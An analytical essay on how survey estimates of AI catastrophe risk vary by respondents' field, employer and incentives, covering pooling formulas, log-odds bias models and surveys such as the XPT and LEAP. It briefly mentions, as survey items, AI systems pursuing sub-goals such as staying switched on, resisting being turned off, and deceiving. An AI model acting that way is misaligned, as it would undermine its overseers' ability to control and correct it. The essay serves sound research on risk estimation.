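# Correcting expert estimates of AI danger for the respondents' field, employer and incentives

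## What positional bias is, and how it differs from disagreement

Positional bias is the part of a person's error that comes from their field, employer or incentives rather than from evidence. It matters particularly for estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction by 2100. Survey organisers have asked for this probability from people who study AI safety, people who build AI systems and generalists with good records in forecasting contests, and the groups give very different answers. A government that wants one figure has to decide what to make of the gap, which may come partly from honest disagreement about evidence that is hard to interpret and partly from who employs the respondents.

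Researchers have proposed correcting for positional bias by counting each field equally, discounting people with a stake, giving more weight to people who do well on test questions, or paying people for predicting one another's answers. It is uncertain whether any of these methods works for AI, because if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to check the estimates.

### From judgment to a number

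Insurers estimate the probability of a car crash from past crashes among similar drivers. Scientists estimate the probability of large asteroid impacts, which nobody has seen, by extrapolating from thousands of small ones. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that neither method works for AI. No set of past events (a "reference class") resembles losing control of a superintelligent system, and no theory of technology and government allows extrapolation as physics does for asteroids. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgment, which varies widely. In one 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median generalist put it at 0.38%.

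The essay concludes that governments should not act on such figures. That may be right, but *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), a statistician's review of the subject, argues that essentially all of science relies on judgment, and that it should be exercised carefully. Elicitation is a way of getting probabilities or ranges from people. The procedure is formal because small changes in the question change people's answers. In an experiment the review describes, about 180 people on training courses judged how many Muslims the 2011 census had counted in England and Wales. Half were first asked for the probability that the number exceeded 8 million, and the other half were asked about 2 million first. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both questions. This error doesn't come from anyone's employer, and it would presumably affect safety researchers and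 engineers alike.

Organisers can combine several experts' answers in two ways. They can have the experts talk until they agree, which lets the experts share what they know but also lets the senior and the loud prevail. Or they can pool the answers by applying a formula to the separate probabilities, which gives a pooled estimate. No formula is generally accepted. *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* cites 1985 work by French, who set out two reasonable consistency conditions and reported that no fixed pooling rule satisfies both. The review also asks of any pooled figure, "Whose probability distribution is this?" A figure produced by a formula is not the belief of any of the experts, so it doesn't carry an expert's authority.

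### Selection, information and incentive

A person's position can move their answer in three ways, and only some of the movement is error.

Selection begins before people take a job, because those who already fear AI go into safety work and those who do not are more willing to join AI companies. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* similarly argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to become AI researchers, so a survey of AI researchers will tend to find early dates for human-level AI. Selection also affects who answers surveys. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, had an estimated response rate of 10%, and people already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

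Neal (2016) measured selection more directly in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asking 206 American forensic psychologists which side they would work for in death-penalty cases and scoring their support for the death penalty from 1 to 9. The 18 who would work for the defence but not the prosecution averaged 2.04, while the 140 who would work for any party averaged 3.33. So these experts' opinions affected which side they would work for before any lawyer paid them. The survey could show this only for the defence, because nobody in the sample would work for the prosecution alone. It also recorded what people said they would do, not the cases they took.

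People with different information should give different estimates, and that disagreement is not bias. An engineer at an AI company may have watched unreleased models succeed or fail at things outsiders can only guess about. A safety researcher has probably read more of the arguments about loss of control, and a generalist may know better how often dramatic predictions come true. Forecasters can disagree while all of them are calibrated, meaning that the events to which they give 30% happen 30% of the time. Suppose it rains on 45% of days in a town. A resident who knows only that will say 45% every morning, while a neighbour with a radar screen will say 90% on some mornings and 5% on others. Over a year, both can be perfectly calibrated. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) bases its method of pooling forecasts on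 forecasters of this kind.

Incentive covers pay, shares, status and funding. *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011) isolated it in a laboratory experiment with 145 Oxford students, who all saw the same charts of past wheat prices and predicted a later price. Some students were "farmers", whose payment rose with the price, and the rest were "bakers", whose payment fell with it. Everybody could also earn a bonus for accuracy. On average, farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, on a scale from £4,000 to £16,000. Raising the top accuracy bonus from £1 to £5 did not shrink the difference, and the difference was larger on the charts that left students less sure. That last result is a concern for estimates of AI danger, because almost everybody is unsure about AI. However, the students stood to gain only a few pounds, and the difference was under 4% of the range.

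Professionals show positional bias too. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to rate how dangerous offenders were from the same case files. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than those who believed the defence had. According to Neal, the difference reached 0.85 standard deviations on some measures, which is large by the standards of psychology. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* lists two explanations from other researchers, a feeling of being on a team and a kind of tunnel vision in which the expert dwells on whatever suits the client.

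The two courtroom studies cover the same profession and find effects of both selection and incentive. Such influences are much harder to separate in AI, because no experimenter can randomly assign people to spend ten years at a safety institute or an AI company. A survey reaches respondents only after their earlier beliefs have steered them into a job, where they have learned things and drawn a salary.

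### Motives that point both ways

An estimate is easy to explain away by pointing to the interests of the person who gave it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* does this for each group usually asked, always giving reasons to think the estimates are too high. In its account, AI researchers chose the field because they think AI can change the world, and a technology that powerful could also do great harm. Among safety researchers, a high estimate has become a way to show commitment. Forecasters overlap with communities that worry about extinction, and some contests impose an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so it is prudent to round up.

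Each of these explanations has a counterpart that predicts the opposite bias. AI researchers and engineers have salaries and shares that depend on the public staying calm, and few people like to think their own work is dangerous. Forecasters have built reputations on not falling for dramatic claims. Even safety researchers have a reason to give low estimates, since they want officials and professors to take them seriously. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* described noticing this after two conversations with people whom high figures might put off. Looking back, the commenter felt that the probabilities they had given for transformative AI within ten years seemed uncharacteristically low.

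Wishful thinking may also bias every group of respondents. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people had to identify patterns on a screen. Participants were worse at recognising patterns that could bring an electric shock or a loss of money, especially when the patterns were harder to read. Extinction is very different from a mild shock, but if the effect carries over, it would lower every group's estimates.

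Having a motive to give a particular estimate doesn't make the estimate wrong. A fire chief whose budget depends on fires can still be right that a building's wiring is dangerous. But a large shareholding probably influences people more than the approval of academic colleagues does, and a strong motive is a fair reason to examine an estimate more closely. That means finding out in which direction the person is biased and by how much. The courtroom experiment could do this because it kept the case files the same and changed only the client.

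### Distance from the truth

Bias is distance from the truth in a consistent direction, but for a probability it is not obvious what the truth is. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* describes two options. A forecast can estimate the outcome itself, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, or it can estimate a "true" probability, a notion the paper calls controversial and avoids. Nobody can check today whether extinction will happen by 2100, so the second option is the workable one. In a modest sense, the true probability is the figure that all the evidence available now would support, if one person had all of it and no stake in the answer.

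On that reading, if two groups give different typical answers, at least one of them is off, but the gap alone isn't enough to tell which one or why. A group can be off because it lacks facts that the other group has. AI Impacts has this problem with its own evidence. In the predictions it examined, the median researcher working on artificial general intelligence expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. Selection would produce such a gap, but AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to exclude as the explanation. Groups that agree may also all be wrong by the same amount, as they would be if everyone were equally reluctant to believe bad news.

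A simple model keeps these things apart. It uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), because ordinary percentages squash small probabilities together. On the log-odds scale 10% is −2.2, 1% is −4.6 and 0.1% is −6.9, so the step from 1% down to 0.1% is about as long as the step from 10% down to 1%. The model is:

stated log-odds = true log-odds + group offset + personal error

Everyone in a group shares the same offset, while personal error differs from one person to the next and averages out to zero. An offset of +1 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.7, which turns a true 2% into 5.3% and a true 20% into 40%. Asking more members of the same group averages out the personal errors but leaves the offset unchanged. *Partial Information Framework* (2015), a statistical treatment of how to combine estimates, therefore recommends removing the bias before combining them.

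*A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) uses an additive term of the same kind. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2014) instead multiplies the true log-odds by a constant to get each group's log-odds. The constant makes a group's estimates too extreme or too cautious on every question, whereas an offset makes them too high or too low, which is closer to what people accuse each other of in arguments about AI. Both models are crude. The offset includes the effects of everything a group's members share, including ignorance, so it equals positional bias only if the groups have seen much the same evidence.

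### Six people and three answers

In an invented example of the arithmetic, two safety researchers, two engineers at AI companies and two generalist forecasters sit on a panel, and each gives a probability of catastrophe.

| Panel member | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher | 20% | −1.39 |
| Safety researcher | 10% | −2.20 |
| AI-company engineer | 5% | −2.94 |
| AI-company engineer | 2% | −3.89 |
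| Generalist forecaster | 0.4% | −5.52 |
| Generalist forecaster | 0.2% | −6.21 |

The mean of the six probabilities is 6.3%. The median, halfway between the two middle answers, is 3.5%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2.4%, which is calculated by multiplying the six odds together, taking the sixth root and converting the result back into a probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a thesis on combining forecasts, describes this method more simply as averaging the log-odds, which here gives −3.69.

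The formulas give different results because they weight people's estimates differently. One safety researcher's estimate makes up more than half of the sum used to calculate the mean. If both generalists cut their estimates tenfold, the mean would fall only from 6.3% to 6.2%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 2.4% to 1.1%. People who distrust high estimates will prefer the geometric mean of odds, and people who think the generalists haven't studied the subject will prefer the mean.

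Averaging log-odds preserves the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand, which the mean of the probabilities barely reflects. *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the results of averaging log-odds do not add up. Suppose one expert gives 10% to catastrophe from a runaway AI and 1% to catastrophe from deliberate misuse, and treats the two as exclusive, while a second expert has the figures the other way round. Both put the total at 11%. Averaging the log-odds gives 3.24% for each kind, or about 6.5% together, but 11% for the total. The mean avoids this. It is also the natural choice for someone who thinks that exactly one panel member is right and has no idea which.

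Before any correction for bias, the highest pooled estimate is 2.6 times the lowest. The choice between two pooling formulas that both look neutral could therefore change the result more than a correction meant to halve the safety researchers' influence.

### Scores, and questions without answers

In most forecasting, people eventually learn which panel members were inaccurate. They can grade each forecast against the outcome with a formula called a scoring rule. One such rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A person who said 20% scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. The score is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 20% and says so expects to score 0.16. Reporting 5% instead would raise that to about 0.18, and reporting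 40% would raise it to 0.20.

Satopää and colleagues used forecasts from 2,365 volunteers on 166 political and economic events between 2011 and 2013. The forecasters knew they would be graded with Brier scores, and a question such as whether the Nikkei index would finish above 9,500 on a certain Friday was settled by that evening. Extinction by 2100 is an unresolvable question, meaning that its answer will come too late to score the people who answered it, or will never come. If the catastrophe happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If it does not, we will learn this decades after the decisions have been made, and a single non-event cannot show whether 0.2% or 10% was the better estimate.

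Without known outcomes, the offset model cannot separate the true log-odds from a bias shared by every group. If you add 1 to the true log-odds and subtract 1 from every group's offset, the six answers stay the same. Satopää and colleagues had the same problem in their multiplicative version, where the forecasts alone determined only the ratios between the groups' biases. They set one group's bias to 1 as a reference, then used the known outcomes to find the constant that gave the pooled forecasts the best score. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* also depends on outcomes, because it defines bias by what experts say, on average, about events that happen and events that do not. Weighted averages need outcomes too, since Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, class them with the techniques that require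 data on past performance.

Nobody has such a record for the end of humanity. Any method for correcting the panel must therefore get some information about the offsets from somewhere other than the panel's six answers, and the method is only as good as that information.

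## How far estimates of AI danger differ by field and employer

Before correcting a panel for its members' positions, an organiser needs to know how much those positions affect their answers. An ideal survey would use one clearly worded question to collect probabilities of catastrophe from staff at AI companies, universities and safety organisations, and report the results for each type of employer. No recent survey does this well. Some organisers recorded where people worked but asked only for opinions or worries. Others asked for probabilities of catastrophe but published one figure for all experts. The most detailed comparison of professions is about economic growth. Together, these surveys still give a fair idea of how big the gaps between groups are and how much people in the same job disagree.

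### Safety researchers, academics and company staff

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked AI experts how strongly they agreed with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and averaged the answers by job. In these statements, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) meant AI that does scientific research better than the best human scientists. Four of the statements relate most directly to danger.

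| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Company staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers answered very differently from everyone else. They scored 1.7 points lower than academics on whether the risks are overstated, a gap 1.4 times the standard deviation of all the answers. Academics and company staff never differed by more than 0.3 points, and not always in the direction you would expect if salaries biased the answers. Company staff were slightly more likely to call the risks overstated, but slightly less confident that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI.

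These averages probably come from only seven safety researchers and fourteen company staff, since all nine averages for the researchers are whole numbers divided by seven and all nine for the staff are whole numbers divided by fourteen. With fourteen people, chance alone could easily move an average by 0.3. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which funded the survey.

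Field thinks much of the disagreement comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. The answers fell into two clusters, one treating future AI as a tool that people control and the other as an agent with drives of its own. Respondents who held the tool view tended to know less about safety research. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

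The evidence for this explanation is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in those answers. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it, which would produce the same correlation. Field tested the effect of reading by giving each participant one of four short texts at random, three of which warned about advanced technology. Opinions barely changed, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test of the effect of years in a field. The safety researchers, for their part, knew somewhat less about standard machine-learning methods.

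If Field is right, part of the gap reflects information rather than bias, and shrinking the safety researchers' estimates would discard some of that information. If Field is wrong, more of the gap comes from selection.

A much larger survey compares universities with companies, but does not separate out safety organisations. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses collected in the summer of 2024 from people who had written AI papers. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations. When asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

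The differences by employer were small. Company researchers were more likely than university researchers to think that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, and to name hype (7% against 4%) or job losses (9% against 7%) as their main worry. When asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission to train on people's work, 43% of company researchers and 47% of academics said yes. O'Donovan and colleagues did not count that difference as significant, though company staff might be expected to side with their employers on this question. Expectations about the technology seem to have mattered more. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not.

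The 3% figure is compatible with high estimates of extinction risk, because a researcher can put extinction at 5% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that questions asking for probabilities hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. But their own question asks for top worries, and the answers can't be turned into a probability estimate.

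### Professions on the same panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has asked a fixed panel for probabilities about AI roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, which has 339 experts drawn from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. Members of the public and "superforecasters" answer the same questions. Superforecasters are generalists selected for their accuracy on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions in earlier tournaments.

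The LEAP panel is broad, but few of its experts work for the leading AI companies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which used LEAP as a comparison for its own survey, counted 68 economists and 76 industry experts in LEAP's early waves. Only 20 of the industry experts, about 6% of all the experts, worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. That is too few to support a reliable figure for any one company.

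In the first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found that differences between the professions were small and rarely statistically significant. Individual experts differed far more than the professions did. A quarter of them expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs AI had helped discover, while another quarter expected less than 10%. These questions were about progress and adoption, so the professions may still disagree about danger.

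The April and May 2026 wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), came closer to the subject by asking how much AI will matter. Panel members assigned probabilities to levels of technological impact, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters gave nearly identical probabilities of 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

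Among people who answered both times, nine months apart, the gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89. On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The superforecasters' median date for an AI that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2028, and the experts' was 2030.

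This makes it hard to correct a group's estimates with a fixed offset. An offset fitted to the two groups in the summer of 2025 would have been about twice as large as needed by the following spring. A technology can also have an enormous impact and do little harm. About 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 42% of the public.

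### Probabilities of catastrophe

The best-known gap between groups of forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Some accounts swap these two figures, but 88 superforecasters answered the question on AI catastrophe, so there must have been more than 80 of them. The median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among the superforecasters and 3% among the AI specialists in the expert group. The AI specialists' odds were about eight times as high, a difference of 2.1 in log-odds.

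People who cite the tournament often report only one of its two estimates. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) write in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that its forecasters estimated roughly a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century, but that figure is the AI experts' median. The larger group in the tournament gave an estimate about eight times lower.

In their own survey, Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 types of AI risk was to cause catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, received the highest average estimate, 21.5%.

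The published results don't divide the experts by employer. Saeri and colleagues argue that reporting only in aggregate limits the influence of individual interests. Averaging over 272 people does dilute any one person's interest, but it doesn't remove the effect of an interest that many of them share, and it prevents readers from checking for one.

LEAP's experts gave probabilities of catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports their medians under different assumptions about how fast AI progresses by 2030, but doesn't break them down by employer. The 2023 AI Impacts survey has the largest sample of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares one of that survey's questions with a nearly identical one put to the audience of an event at Harvard.

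| Who answered | What they gave a probability for | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% (median) |
| Audience at a Harvard event | Nearly the same question | about 50% (median) |
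| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by 2030, from dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (mean) |

Wording affects estimates so much that two groups' figures are comparable only if both groups answered the same question. The same LEAP experts gave 62% or 2% depending on the size of the disaster, the deadline and the assumed speed of progress. The Delphi experts' 21.5% is much higher than the XPT figures, but a financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count, and the scale also included harms to democracy and privacy. Even a small change may matter. The Harvard organisers added "unimpeded" to their question, offered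 ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years later. Their respondents had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk. Any of these differences could account for part of the tenfold gap, though self-selection probably accounts for a large part.

Superforecasters gave lower estimates than experts in the XPT, but higher ones on the smaller harm event, where both groups answered the same question. The median superforecaster gave 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. Superforecasters may be sceptical mainly of the most extreme outcomes, or they may have changed their minds since 2022. These two questions are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

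Some of the gap on extinction could come from different expectations about progress. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100. Four years later, LEAP's experts gave a similar estimate of 2% for a world of slow progress, but their estimate for rapid progress was five times higher. Two people could therefore agree on the danger in each scenario and still give very different overall estimates because they expect different rates of progress.

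Professions don't seem to differ enough in their forecasts of AI progress to produce a large gap in their estimates of catastrophe. Karger and colleagues report in their appendix that in February 2026 the median probability LEAP members gave to rapid progress by 2030 was 15% among computer scientists, 20% among economists and 23% among industry and policy experts. If we put the chance of catastrophe at 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress, and treat everything short of rapid progress as slow, the computer scientists' estimate is 0.15 × 10% + 0.85 × 2% = 3.2%, and the industry and policy experts' is 3.8%. Among economists, the middle half of answers on rapid progress ran from 10% to 30%, which would put their estimates of catastrophe between 2.8% and 4.4%. This calculation is rough, since medians for different questions needn't come from the same people, but the spread among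 economists is more than twice the gap between computer scientists and industry and policy experts.

### Climate damage and toxic chemicals

Large gaps between fields also appear on subjects other than AI. In 1994 the economist William Nordhaus published a survey of 19 experts on how much climate change would reduce world output. The natural scientists' estimates were roughly 20 to 30 times as high as the mainstream economists'. That ratio is larger than the one between AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT, even though Nordhaus's respondents could draw on decades of measurements. The economists knew more about how economies adapt and the scientists knew more about what warming does to ecosystems, so the gap might have been due to information, training or both.

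Toxicology is a closer parallel for differences by employer. In surveys from the early 1990s, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that toxicologists in industry judged chemicals less dangerous than toxicologists in universities did. Both groups had trained in the same science, so a difference in field is unlikely to explain the gap. But like surveys of AI experts, these surveys could not separate the effects of selection from those of incentives.

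### Disagreement inside each group

A correction by group shifts everyone in a group by the same amount, or gives them all the same weight. It can remove differences between the groups' typical answers, but people in the same group will disagree as much as before. The effect of a correction therefore depends on how much of the total variation lies between groups.

Karger and colleagues provide the best data on differences by field and employer, although they studied AI's economic effects rather than its danger. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average. For most results they merged the company staff with the policy researchers as "AI experts", so even this survey offers little comparison by employer.

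The groups barely differed when forecasting American economic growth without any assumption about AI. Their median forecasts of annual growth were 2.4% or 2.5% for around 2030 and 2.5% to 3.0% for 2050. The gaps were larger when people had to assume rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

| Group | Median forecast of annual growth around 2050, given rapid AI progress | Middle half of the answers |
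|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 3.0% to 4.5% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 3.1% to 10.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 2.6% to 5.0% |
| Public | 4.5% | 3.1% to 7.0% |

The largest gap between two groups' medians is 1.8 percentage points, between economists and AI experts, but the middle half of the AI experts' answers spans almost 7 points. Part of that spread could come from a difference between company staff and policy researchers, which these figures can't show because they combine the two groups.

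To measure the disagreement more exactly, Karger and colleagues turned each person's forecasts into a probability distribution and pooled the distributions. The variance of a pooled distribution, which measures its spread, divides into two parts:

total variance = average of each person's own variance + variance of people's mean forecasts

The average of the forecasters' individual variances reflects uncertainty, and the variance of their mean forecasts reflects disagreement. Suppose one forecaster expects growth of 2% and another expects 4%, each with a standard deviation of 2 points. Uncertainty contributes 2² = 4 to the total variance, and disagreement contributes 1 because each mean is one point from the average of 3%. Disagreement therefore makes up a fifth of the total.

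They then split both parts again, according to whether the variation came from not knowing how fast AI will progress or from not knowing what would happen at a given speed. For the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the results were:

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth at a given speed of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth at a given speed of AI progress | 16.1% |
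| Each person's uncertainty about the speed of AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about the speed of AI progress | 0.3% |

Economists disagreed with one another much less than they doubted their own forecasts, and they disagreed almost entirely about the consequences of AI rather than how fast it will progress. However, Karger and colleagues note that two people who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different AI systems, so some of the apparent disagreement about consequences may be about capabilities.

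Disagreement between forecasters accounts for a larger share of the total variance on questions about the more distant future. On the proportion of Americans who will be working or looking for work in 2050, disagreement made up 62% of the total variance among AI experts and about 26% among superforecasters.

These shares describe variation within one group at a time, but the appendix also pools economists and AI experts, which allows a rough estimate of how much the gap between the two groups contributes. For forecasts of growth in 2050, the standard deviation is 2.17 points among economists, 2.29 among AI experts and 2.24 for everyone together. If the two groups' forecasts had centred on very different values, the pooled spread would have been well above that of either group. Depending on how much weight each group carries, the gap accounts for about 1% or 2% of the total variance and less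 than a tenth of the disagreement, so even a perfect correction for profession would hardly change the spread of these forecasts.

Forecasts of growth may be a poor guide to forecasts of extinction, since economists have a century of growth figures to draw on. But answers in the one large sample on extinction also vary widely within a single field. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Half of them gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. All of them had published at major AI conferences or in AI journals. Shifting every AI researcher's estimate by the same amount in log-odds would leave the sceptics and the worried as far apart on that scale as they were.

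The invented six-person panel is much tidier than this, and no survey of real experts supports expecting groups to separate so clearly. In log-odds, its safety researchers average −1.79, its engineers −3.42 and its generalists −5.87, and the two people in each group are close together. About 94% of the panel's variance lies between the groups. If an organiser shifted all three groups to the same average, the six estimates would range from 1.5% to 3.8% instead of from 0.2% to 20%.

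Differences within a group are also affected by positional bias. One engineer may hold shares worth millions while a colleague has already decided to resign, and a group average combines their answers. Correcting for this bias would require information about individuals, which none of these surveys published alongside respondents' probabilities of catastrophe.

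## Reweighting groups and discounting interested parties

Survey organisers usually know a respondent's field and type of employer, but little else about their position. With only that information, they can change how much each group counts, subtract an estimate of each group's bias, or put less trust in people who gain from being believed. They could do any of this in an afternoon, before any forecast can be checked. But each correction depends on a judgment about the groups that organisers can't get from the respondents' answers.

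### Choosing a target population

If a poll reaches too many pensioners, pollsters routinely reweight the sample by counting each pensioner's answer for less. The organiser of an expert panel can do the same by choosing the population the panel should represent, finding each group's share of it, and averaging the answers within each group. The reweighted estimate is the sum of these averages, each multiplied by its group's share.

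In the invented six-person panel, the safety researchers average 15%, the AI-company engineers 3.5% and the generalist forecasters 0.3%. Suppose the organiser wants the panel to stand for everybody who works on AI or makes forecasts about it, and thinks that 10% of them are safety researchers, 60% work for AI companies and 30% are generalists. The pooled estimate is:

0.10 × 15% + 0.60 × 3.5% + 0.30 × 0.3% = 3.7%

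Another organiser wants the panel to represent people who have spent time on the question of catastrophe, and sets the shares at 60%, 10% and 30%. The same six answers then give 9.4%. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities gives 1.8% with the first set of weights and 4.0% with the second, so the estimate still more than doubles.

Pollsters don't have this problem, because they want to know what the electorate will do and the electorate is a definite set of people. When the aim is to find out how dangerous AI is, no population is the obvious one to match. A perfectly representative panel of AI researchers would show only what AI researchers believe. The size of a profession also depends on salaries and grants, which have little to do with how accurate its members are. If donors paid for twice as many safety researchers, the ratio of 10:60:30 would become 20:60:30 and the estimate would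 rise from 3.7% to 4.7%, although the danger would be no greater and might have fallen.

Weighting people by how much they have studied the subject sounds more promising. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the full report of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, asked researchers how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Of those who had thought about it a lot, 71% gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, compared with 34% of those who had thought about it little. The size of this difference is uncertain, since another table in the same appendix gives a median of 5% for both people who had thought more and people who had thought less, perhaps because it divides them differently. Grace and colleagues also note that thinking about a topic may improve people's predictions,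 but that people may think about it because they were already worried. Giving these people extra weight would improve the overall estimate through the first effect and bias it through the second, and the survey can't show which effect is larger.

Reweighting is better suited to correcting for who happened to be recruited. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day be able to do most jobs as well as a typical human, and to estimate the probability that the long-run effect on humanity would be an existential catastrophe.

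| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 111 | 72 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences, so the attendees knew who was asking, and they replied much more often than the Greek researchers. If every reply counts equally, the average is 17%. (Müller and Bostrom report 18%, perhaps because of rounding or skipped questions.) If each group counts in proportion to the number of people invited, each Greek reply counts about three times as much and each AGI reply about half as much, and the average falls to 12%.

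This removes the effect of the response rates, but the new weights are hardly better. The Greek association now carries 46% of the weight because it has a long mailing list, while the hundred most-cited authors in the world carry 18%. Counting the four groups equally gives an estimate of 14%, which depends just as much on which groups Müller and Bostrom chose to invite.

The same problem would affect any survey that invited safety specialists alongside other researchers. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists two surveys of people working on AI safety and governance, which received 44 replies from about 117 people and 75 from 135 (56%). The 2023 general survey of AI researchers had a response rate of 15%. If an organiser invited equal numbers from two pools with response rates of 56% and 15%, safety specialists would supply almost four-fifths of the answers. Reweighting can correct this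 if the organiser has put people in the right groups. AI Impacts mentions that one of its staff was invited to the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament, as an AI expert, although he was not one.

### Researchers who decline

Reweighting also assumes that the people in a group who reply would answer much like those who don't, which statisticians call "selection on observables". *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) is a careful example. The organisers knew the field, academic age, publication and citation rates, and previous AI involvement of every scientist they had contacted. They gave more weight to the types of scientist who seldom replied, and their results hardly changed. This suggests that uneven response rates across those characteristics didn't bias the results much, but it doesn't rule out bias from an opinion that itself stops people from replying.

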